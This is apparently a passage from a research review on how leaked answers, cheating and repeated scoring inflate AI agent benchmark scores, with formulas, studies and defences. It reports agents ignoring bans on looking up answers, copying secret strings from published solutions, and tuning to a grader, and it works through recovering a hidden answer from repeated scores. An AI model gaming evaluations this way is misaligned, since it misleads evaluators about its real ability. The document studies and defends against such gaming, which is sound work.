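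### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varied both the ban and the availability of the answer on scientific tasks. An evaluator could do so with a fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus. *LiveBrowseComp* already uses two of the necessary tests: its test without tools, and another that keeps the search tool but removes the documents that support the answer. Adding the ban gives four conditions:

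| Condition | Search tool | Documents with the answer | Ban on lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | No | No | Not needed |
| Answer removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer present, ban | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer present, no ban | Yes | Yes | No |

Let $P_{\text{removed}}$, $P_{\text{ban}}$ and $P_{\text{free}}$ be the pass rates in the last three conditions. The share of the advantage from lookups that the ban eliminates is

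$$E = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{ban}} - P_{\text{removed}}}{P_{\text{free}} - P_{\text{removed}}}.$$

If an agent passes 20% of the tasks with the answer removed, 60% with free access and 28% under the ban, then $E$ is 0.8, meaning the ban eliminated four fifths of the advantage of free access. The evaluator can calculate this without auditing any transcripts. The memory-only condition gives a rough idea of how much of the 20% could be recall.

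The experiment would have to be large. With pass rates around 30%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points with 80% power takes about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

runs per condition, or fewer if the evaluator compares results task by task. Tu and colleagues made the same number of public runs, at an estimated cost of $17,100 in model fees.

A further variation could detect tuning, which transcript audits are bad at detecting. The evaluator would change the published value in some copies of the collection, say from 748 stars to 790, and leave the data alone. If agents ignore the published value, their average answer should be the same in both versions. If the average rises by 21 when the published value rises by 42, the value has half as much influence as it would if every agent copied it. The evaluator would have to change every mention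 of the value to match, and a careful agent might still notice that the paper disagrees with the data. The method would work best for obscure results that models are unlikely to remember.

The result would apply only to the models, tasks and wording tested, so evaluators would need to repeat the experiment as new models came out. But anyone who has built a collection without the answers can also use it for the benchmark itself, and then the score no longer depends on whether agents obey the ban.

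## How far leakage raises scores

Some agents will look up answers even when told not to, so readers of a benchmark score need to know how many points this could add. A leaked answer raises the score only if the agent finds it and would otherwise have got the task wrong.

Suppose an agent retrieves the answer on a share $r$ of the tasks. Let $b$ be its accuracy on those tasks with the leak, and $a$ its accuracy on the same tasks without it. The remaining tasks contribute the same amount either way, so the leak inflates the overall score by

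$$I = r\,(b - a).$$

If an agent finds the answers to 10% of the tasks, gets 95% of these right and would have got 60% right unaided, the inflation is $0.10 \times (0.95 - 0.60)$, or 3.5 percentage points. Inflation can't exceed $r$, the share of tasks whose answers the agent finds, and it is small if the agent could have solved most of those tasks anyway. In Wang and colleagues' study of medical questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so searching, including any use of leaked answers, added only about 2 points.

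### Why leaked and unleaked tasks are hard to compare

An evaluator can estimate $r$ and $b$ from transcripts and scores. The difficulty is $a$, because the agent did have the leak on those tasks. A tempting shortcut is to use $c$, the agent's accuracy on the tasks where it found no leak. The measured gap is then

$$b - c = (b - a) + (a - c).$$

The gap in scores between leaked tasks and other tasks combines the effect of the leak with any difference in difficulty between the two groups. Leaked tasks could be easier, because well-known facts are easier to answer and people copy them more often. They could also be harder, because an agent that is stuck keeps searching and has more chances to come across a leak. Suppose an agent would solve 40% of the leaked tasks unaided, solves 75% of them with the leak, and solves 70% of the other tasks. The gap is only 5 points, although the leak raises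 the score on the tasks it affects by 35 points.

It is better to block the source of the leak, run the same tasks again, and see how far the score drops. This estimate will be too low if the agent finds the answer on another site, and too high if the blocked site also had legitimate information. It also covers only answers the agent retrieves, not answers the model recalls from training.

### Scale AI's blocking experiment

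In an August 2025 study, Han and colleagues at Scale AI made both comparisons with three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets users block sites, allow only certain sites, or exclude pages from after a given date.

The agents answered questions from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has difficult graduate-level science questions. Each agent attempted the GPQA questions four times. An attempt counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

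| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The test is crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looks for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it misses copies uploaded under another name.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, a gain of about 7 points, while Deep Research gained only 1.3. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and sometimes did slightly worse.

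Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy fell by about 15% (presumably percentage points). Blocking also lowered Deep Research's accuracy on GPQA. The first comparison didn't show this effect, probably because the contaminated questions were harder than average. With only 84 contaminated questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.25/84}$, or 5.5 points, so the 15-point drop is a rough estimate.

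Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under five search conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything else | Slightly below the default |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Below the default, especially for Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam |
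| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| No search | Nothing | Far below the default |

With search, Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Most of this gain remained when Hugging Face was blocked, but some of the remaining gain could come from copies of the benchmarks on other sites. The date cutoff should remove those copies, since nobody can repost a benchmark before its release. But it also removes ordinary new pages, and Perplexity's filter can miss pages without a date, so the difference in scores between the default search and the search with the cutoff doesn't measure the effect of leaks alone.

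GPQA was the exception, because its scores barely changed under any condition. Han and colleagues conclude that the agents could answer most of its questions without the web. In the formula, $a$ was already close to $b$, so leaks could raise the score only slightly.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the effect on the overall score is

$$0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.034 \times 20 \approx 0.7$$

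percentage points. The lower figure uses the blocking experiment, and the higher one uses Deep Research's gap between contaminated and other questions. Either is small next to the tripling of the score from search, but not next to the differences between models. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this benchmark.

The estimate covers only one website and older agents, which Perplexity served in May and June 2025. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews. Newer agents seem able to read such pages. In the 2026 transcripts that Pang and colleagues published, agents opened them and read the answers. Today's agents may therefore find more leaks, though they can also solve more of the questions without leaked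 answers.

### Which leaks matter

Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and graded each leak as a link to a benchmark, exposed question wording or an explicit answer. They counted an answer as explicit only if it appeared with the question's exact wording, so the answer to a similar question about a patient of a different age did not count.

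The 4% comes from a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score and its score on the questions where its searches turned up no link to a benchmark. The same subtraction gives very different results on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | All questions | Questions without a benchmark link | Difference in points | Questions with an explicit answer |
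|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 24.8% | 20.8% | +4 | 3 of 149 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 37.6% | +3 | 23 of 2,450 |
| Medbullets | 76.2% | 74.4% | +2 | 9 of 298 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 94.9% | 94.2% | +1 | 42 of 544 |
| MedQA | 91.3% | 92.8% | −2 | 34 of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | 90.2% | −3 | 507 of 2,089 |

MedMCQA has by far the most leaked answers, but its difference is negative. Leaked answers are very unlikely to have lowered the score by 3 points, so the comparison must mostly reflect which questions were harder. The 4% is doubtful for the same reason. The agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, so those answers could have added at most 2 points, even if it would have got all 3 questions wrong without them.

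The study is more convincing about which kind of leak matters. Once the agent had found an explicit answer, it was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach the correct answer at any later step, depending on the benchmark. Links to a benchmark and exposed question wording had no such effect, with ratios either below 1 or statistically indistinguishable from 1. Counting every visit to a benchmark's page as cheating will therefore overstate the problem.

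For MedMCQA, the formula gives a range. The agent found explicit answers to 24.3% of the questions and got 94.9% of those right. Nobody blocked the leaks, so $a$ is unknown, but the study offers some possible stand-ins:

| Assumed accuracy without the leak | Where the assumption comes from | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Questions without a benchmark link | 1 |
| 72% | The agent's score on the whole benchmark without web search | 5 |
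| 62% | Questions where the agent found the wording but not the answer | 8 |

Web search raised the agent's score on this benchmark by 15 points. Leaked answers could account for less than a tenth of that gain or about half of it. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaking pages blocked would narrow this down.

### Security puzzles

Leaks can raise scores much more in computer security. *CTFusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hacking agent solved 12.6% of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, a set of past competition problems, and 24.1% after its developers added web search. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied the secret string directly, and in the other 8 it followed a published solution. Cheating doesn't explain all of the 11.5-point gain, because search also helps agents legitimately, for example by finding software documentation.

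The study by Kouremetis and colleagues of 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles allows a closer estimate. With no rule against cheating, the agents passed 41.5% of their runs, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Removing those passes leaves

$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) \approx 26.1\% .$$

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap of about 15 points to cheating, which assumes that $a$ is zero, meaning that no agent could have solved any puzzle on which it cheated. The 26.1% is therefore a lower bound on what the agents could have scored without cheating.

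The paper's own data show that the apparent gap is only a loose measure of how much cheating inflated scores. Under the strict rule against cheating, the same 22 models solved 34.4% of the puzzles honestly. If that is closer to their real ability, the inflation was about 7 points, less than half of the apparent gap. This is only an estimate, because the stricter prompt might also have changed how hard the agents worked, and an audit can miss some cheating.

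The correction can be much larger for a single model. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. Under the standard rule, it solved 9 puzzles without looking up the solutions, so it had mostly been looking up solutions to puzzles it could solve.

Seven points is about ten times the effect that Han and colleagues' figures imply for Humanity's Last Exam. One reason is that agents passed by cheating in 15% of all runs, while Perplexity's agents found a copy of the exam for only 3% of its questions. But $r$ depends heavily on the set-up. CAISI detected successful cheating in only 0.3% of its own Cybench logs, so those cases could inflate the score by at most 0.3 points.

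### Fresh versions of the same tasks

An evaluator can also estimate inflation by changing the numbers in a task, so that an old answer becomes wrong while the method stays the same. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) does this for 41 types of electrical engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit or scheduling the generators in a small grid. A program recomputes the physics of each submission and scores it between 0 and 1. Another program generates new cases from a private seed by redrawing quantities such as network parameters and load profiles. It keeps only the cases that the benchmark's own solver can solve.

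In June 2026, three agents attempted one public and one fresh case of each type:

| Agent | Mean score, public cases | Mean score, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

If leaked answers had inflated the public scores, the fresh scores should be lower, but all three were slightly higher. With 41 cases, a single failure lowers a score by 0.024, so each difference amounts to about one task. The scores are also too close to the maximum for much inflation to show, and Trashchenkov suggests that the fresh cases may have been marginally easier. The public cases were new as well, so people had had little time to repost them and developers little time to train on them. The result is reassuring about this benchmark in June 2026, but it is weak evidence about older benchmarks.

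Fresh cases can also contain errors. In one, all three agents correctly identified the faulty section of a power network, but the grader marked them wrong because of an off-by-one error. If evaluators don't catch such errors, they will mistake the resulting lower scores for a drop in performance.

*LiveBrowseComp* found a drop of about 30 points, but this is not a comparable estimate because the paper's recent questions were different questions, not new versions of the old ones.

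### Effects on rankings

A leak would do little harm to a ranking if it raised every score equally. It usually doesn't. If two agents have inflations $I_1$ and $I_2$, the leak changes the gap between them by

$$I_1 - I_2 = r_1(b_1 - a_1) - r_2(b_2 - a_2).$$

Leakage can shrink or widen a stronger agent's lead over a weaker one. A better searcher finds more leaks, so it has a higher $r$. An agent that is better at the task itself has a higher $a$, so it gains less from each leak. Suppose both agents find the answers to 20% of the tasks and always use them correctly. If the stronger agent would have solved 80% of these tasks without the answers and the weaker one 50%, leakage adds 4 points to the stronger agent's score and 10 to the weaker one's, so the lead shrinks by 6 points. If instead the stronger agent finds 40% of the answers and the weaker one 10%, the gains are 8 and 5 points, and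 the lead grows by 3.

Agents do differ this much in how many leaks they find, as the MedQA test showed, and they also differ in how readily they use an answer. When the answers were left in the papers on ReplicationBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from joint second to first among the seven models, o4-mini from last to third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from first to fifth.

Removing cheated passes doesn't necessarily put the models in the right order. The table compares six of the 22 models in the Cybench experiment. Each number is out of 23 puzzles.

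| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 tied for second of the 22 models on raw passes and would have ranked eighth if only clean passes counted. It came first when the agents were told not to cheat. Two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 puzzles by chance, so its lead over GPT-5.5 under the standard rule may be chance, but its rise from 8 to 20 puzzles is too large to be. Discarding cheated passes penalizes a capable agent that takes shortcuts, because the evaluator never sees how it would have done without them. Rerunning those tasks without the leak is fairer.

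When two agents' scores are close, even modest inflation can reverse their ranking if it raises one score more than the other. Suppose one agent would score 41% without leaks and another 40%. If leaks add half a point to the first score and 2 points to the second, the published results are 41.5% and 42%.

### Effects on trends

Leaks also distort comparisons over time, because people keep copying a benchmark after its release. Suppose agents' accuracy without leaked answers stays at 50% for two years, and they get 95% right when they find a leaked answer. If the share of questions whose answers they find rises from 2% to 10%, the inflation rises from 0.9 to 4.5 points. The score then rises by 3.6 points even though the agents haven't improved.

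Scores may also fall even as models' abilities improve, if newer models leave leaked answers alone. On ReplicationBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 scored at least as high as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the answers were masked, but less than half as high when the answers were visible. Someone who saw only the scores with visible answers would conclude that Anthropic's models had become much worse at astrophysics.

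Famous results are probably the most likely to leak, since more pages repeat them. If so, a benchmark built from landmark discoveries will overstate agents' abilities more than one built from routine measurements, and averaging scores across both will hide the difference. Designers often prefer famous results because these are well tested and familiar to readers, so designers should report scores on famous and obscure results separately.

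### How much of this applies to scientific analysis

Very little of this evidence comes from tasks in which an agent analyses scientific data. The two studies of search-time contamination used exam and trivia questions, and the largest study of cheating used security puzzles. Ye and colleagues' masking test is the only direct measurement on data analysis tasks, and it covers seven models from 2025 with one unmasked run each.

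The other scientific evidence is indirect. In the experiment-ranking tasks of Tu and colleagues, about 9% of the scored runs met an identifier of the source paper. Even if their average advantage of 0.053 was not chance, it raised the overall score by only

$$0.09 \times 0.053 \approx 0.005,$$

which is negligible next to the best score of 0.478. But those tasks were anonymous, and the agents had to predict results instead of reproducing a published number.

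Novák and colleagues tested current models on real analysis work, but they report no results for tasks with a leaked answer, so their scores don't show how much a leak would raise results. They might be able to estimate the effect of memory from runs they already have. An agent that has let the published Higgs mass influence its program should do unusually well on the sealed worlds where the true mass is close to 125 GeV. This comparison would require enough of the 40 worlds in that task to have such a mass.

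The half-point estimate from exam questions does not apply to scientific reproduction. An agent answering exam questions has to come across a reposted copy to see the answer, which happened for only a few percent of the questions in most of these tests. An agent reproducing a paper often has the paper in front of it, so $r$ could be close to 1. Its accuracy without leaked answers may also be low. The models tested on ReplicationBench solved about a fifth of the tasks, so leakage could raise their scores by up to about 80 points.

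The audit of Frontier Science by Shao and colleagues suggests that leakage sometimes raises scores substantially. The passes it flagged made up 34% of all attempts. The leaks accounted for about 17 points of the 51% pass rate if the models could have solved half of those questions without them, and 34 points if the models could have solved none.

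## Whether one hidden value is enough to judge an analysis

Suppose an agent can't find or remember the hidden value, and its answer still matches. Designers who hide a published value count this as a success, while those who draw new values for every test consider a single match weak evidence. Who is right depends on how often an unsound analysis would match and how often a sound one would miss.

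### Luck and tolerance

Take the Higgs task with a tolerance $\tau$ of 1 GeV. Even a flawless analysis misses the true mass by a random amount, because the sample of collisions is limited. If these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the analysis passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\tau}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where erf is the standard function for the area under the middle of a bell curve. For $s = 1$ GeV this is 68%. Now suppose another agent skips the detector calibration, so its results have the same random errors but are also 2 GeV too high on average. It still passes 16% of the time, when a downward fluctuation cancels the shift. Doubling the tolerance would pass 95% of the sound results, but also half of the shifted ones.

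The evaluator could instead run each program on ten datasets with different hidden masses, and pass any program that matches at least five of them:

| | One dataset | Ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis fails | 32% | 6% |
| Uncalibrated analysis passes | 16% | 1% |

Averaging the errors works even better than counting matches. The random error in a ten-dataset average is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ GeV, so a shift of 2 GeV is about six standard deviations. On one dataset, a sound analysis misses by 2 GeV or more about 5% of the time, and nobody could tell such a miss from a faulty calibration. Novák and colleagues include a penalty for errors that all worlds share. The bins of a single histogram can't replace separate datasets, since one wrong cross section shifts them all.

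In a simplified simulation, Novák and colleagues compared several kinds of flawed analysis with an expert's. With a single world, a flawed analysis outscored the expert in up to 35% of trials. That maximum fell to about 3% with ten worlds and to under 0.5% with twenty. Adding worlds reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make a lenient scoring rule stricter. On the real Higgs mass task, a submission that ignored part of the data still reached 76% of the expert's score.

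A benchmark with one hidden value per task can still measure how an agent does on average. If a share $\theta$ of its analyses are sound and the rest have the calibration fault, the expected pass rate is

$$0.68\,\theta + 0.16\,(1 - \theta).$$

From a pass rate of 42%, the evaluator could infer that about half of the analyses were sound, but could not tell which ones. The inference would also require knowing the two rates, which is rarely possible outside an invented example.

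### Chance thresholds for rankings

For ranking tasks, an evaluator can calculate how well an agent would score by guessing. Four experiments can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order matches the true order 4% of the time, and its Spearman correlation with the true order is at least 0.8 17% of the time. For $n$ experiments without ties, the correlation of a random ranking has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With 16 experiments that is 0.26, and about one random ranking in twenty has a correlation above 0.42.

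Tu and colleagues scored 4,000 random submissions for each task and set the chance threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceeded. The median threshold across the public tasks is 0.44, but for the 17 tasks with fewer than seven experiments, the threshold is between 0.71 and 0.80. Even the best configurations beat the threshold on only 52% of their public tasks.

An agent that scores below the threshold on a task may still have skill, and weak results on many tasks can together be strong evidence of it. ByteDance's Doubao beat the threshold on only 4 of the 16 private tasks, but random rankings would hardly ever reach its average score of 0.32 (P = 0.0004).

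### How repeated scores reveal the answer

An agent that can submit many times and see each score may be able to calculate the hidden values. Collider-Bench's relative $L^2$ distance provides a simple example, although Faroughy and colleagues don't return scores during a run. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

$$d^2 = 1 + \frac{\sum_k \hat{y}_k^2 - 2\sum_k \hat{y}_k r_k}{R}, \qquad R = \sum_k r_k^2 .$$

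Let the hidden histogram be (3, 4), so that $R = 25$. The agent knows none of these numbers and makes three submissions:

| Submission | Squared distance | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | $0.20R = 2r_1 - 1$ |
| (2, 0) | 0.68 | $0.32R = 4r_1 - 4$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.72 | $0.28R = 2r_2 - 1$ |

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $0.08R = 2$, so $R = 25$. The first equation then gives $r_1 = 3$, and the third gives $r_2 = 4$.

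Each exact score gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the $K$ bins and $R$, so $K + 1$ well-chosen submissions are enough to find them all. An all-zero submission adds no information, because its distance is always 1. The sample task in Collider-Bench has four bins, so five such well-chosen submissions would reveal its whole answer.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes a similar calculation that infers individual labels from the overall scores a contest reports. The method earned a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard of a cancer-screening contest.

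An agent can also use repeated scores to tune its work without calculating the answers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's program called the grader 128 times to choose the cut-offs for its classifiers. The classifiers were real, but the agent had tuned the cut-offs on the test data. An automatic judge accepted the run as valid.

Most agents don't seem to exploit repeated scoring this heavily. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a tool that compared their work with the test labels. The study flagged 4.4% of 4,800 runs as probable searches for a better score, though in one run the agent called the tool 111 times. Excluding the flagged runs hardly changed the averages.

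### Defences against repeated scoring

The safest defence is to score each submission once, after the agent has finished, and to give feedback from separate cases. This feedback can still be useful. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, agents see their scores on development cases but are judged on hidden ones. Choosing the attempt with the highest development score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with choosing one at random. The two scores also ranked the 14 models almost identically (correlation 0.96).

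The agent in the example could still closely estimate the hidden histogram if the grader rounded each distance to two decimals. It would get 0.89, 0.82 and 0.85, and the same algebra would then give about (2.9, 3.6). That estimate is within 8% of the hidden histogram and would easily pass Collider-Bench's tolerance of 0.33.

Reporting only pass or fail reveals less, but the agent can still find the value by guessing repeatedly. If a hidden mass lies between 100 and 200 GeV and the tolerance is 1 GeV, 50 guesses spaced 2 GeV apart are certain to include a pass. A limit of five submissions reduces the chance of a lucky pass to 10%, and a limit of one reduces it to 2%.

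The theory behind these defences predates language-model agents. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout, a test set that an analyst can consult many times. If a result on the training data agrees with the result on the holdout, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues proved that the holdout remains reliable for very many checks as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

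*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar rule for competitions. The leaderboard publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With the margin and the rounding both set to 0.1, the three submissions in the example would all receive 0.9, and the algebra would fail.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder against an attack that submits sets of random labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. Rounding scores more finely than about $1/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.016$ doesn't stop this attack, and Kaggle rounded to 0.00001.

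A later experiment suggests that agents perform nearly as well with less feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told research agents only whether each new model beat their best so far. On eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues also note that researchers have reused machine-learning benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the theory allows.

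These guarantees depend on large test sets, in which one score reveals little about any single example. A few coarse scores can reveal most of a four-bin histogram, so the only dependable limit is one scored submission. All copies of an agent must share that limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and a developer whose agents share their scores effectively holds many accounts.

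Private sets can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody attacks them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### Errors in the reference

Even a correct answer key has an uncertainty if its values come from measurements. CMS's four-lepton result for the Higgs mass, 125.04 ± 0.12 GeV, is precise enough for a tolerance of 1 GeV. Other quantities are less well known. If the reference has an independent error with standard deviation $u$, its difference from the agent's result has a standard deviation of

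$$\sqrt{s^2 + u^2}.$$

When $s$, $u$ and the tolerance are all equal, a sound analysis passes 52% of the time, compared with 68% when the reference is exact. A value that the evaluator puts into a simulation is exact.

If the agent analyses the same data as the original paper, the two results share most of their random error and should agree more closely. But a match then mainly shows that the agent repeated the published analysis, including any mistakes in it.

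Collider-Bench's public software only approximates what CMS used, and Faroughy and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.33, the worst result from an agent supervised by a physicist. If every bin is too high by the same fraction, the distance equals that fraction, so an agent can get the cross section wrong by 30% and still pass.

Measurement error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two reactions have true yields of 61% and 62%, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured order will be wrong 36% of the time, and the grader will then penalize an agent that predicted the true order. For this reason, the experts who built the public tasks for Tu and colleagues avoided groups of experiments with nearly equal results.

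### The price of new true values

New true values avoid many of these problems, but they are expensive to produce, so private sets tend to be small. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between two agents' scores. With $N$ tasks, the smallest true difference that an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$\Delta = \frac{2.8\,\sigma_d}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

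Comparing GPT-6 Astra at two effort settings on the public tasks of Tu and colleagues implies a $\sigma_d$ of about 0.27. The detectable difference is then 0.19 with 16 tasks, 0.08 with 100 and 0.04 with 400. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks.

The published comparisons fit this pattern. Of the 78 pairs of configurations, 17 differed significantly on the 100 public tasks, by 0.14 to 0.29. No pair differed significantly on the 16 private tasks, but this doesn't mean the agents are equally good.

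Pass-or-fail results on a few tasks are even less informative. On ten tasks, a difference between two agents is significant under a sign test only if one passes at least six more tasks than the other. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on Collider-Bench, 3 tasks to 2, is therefore too small to rank them. Large test sets aren't always enough to rank entries either. In a Kaggle contest with 8,400 held-out examples, Blum and Hardt compared the top submission with the next nine, and only those in eighth and ninth place were significantly different from it. They used paired tests, which compare two submissions example by example and can detect smaller differences when both tend to fail on the same examples.

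Adding new tasks makes an agent's score much more precise than repeating the same ones does. Tu and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in single-run scores to agents being better at different tasks, and 20% to differences between runs. On those figures, if each agent gets 100 runs, five runs on each of 20 tasks would give an interval about twice as wide as one run on each of 100 tasks.

Adding more sealed worlds doesn't solve this problem, because they all test the same program from the same session. Novák and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the Higgs mass task three times at each of several effort levels. Average scores were 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. Even though every program ran on 40 worlds, scores varied too much between sessions at the same effort level to establish a difference between levels.

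A small private set is also a weak check for leaks in a larger public one. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.24 on the public tasks of Tu and colleagues and 0.21 on the private ones. Given the width of the intervals around these averages, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if it had raised the public score by about 0.33, which is more than the entire public score.
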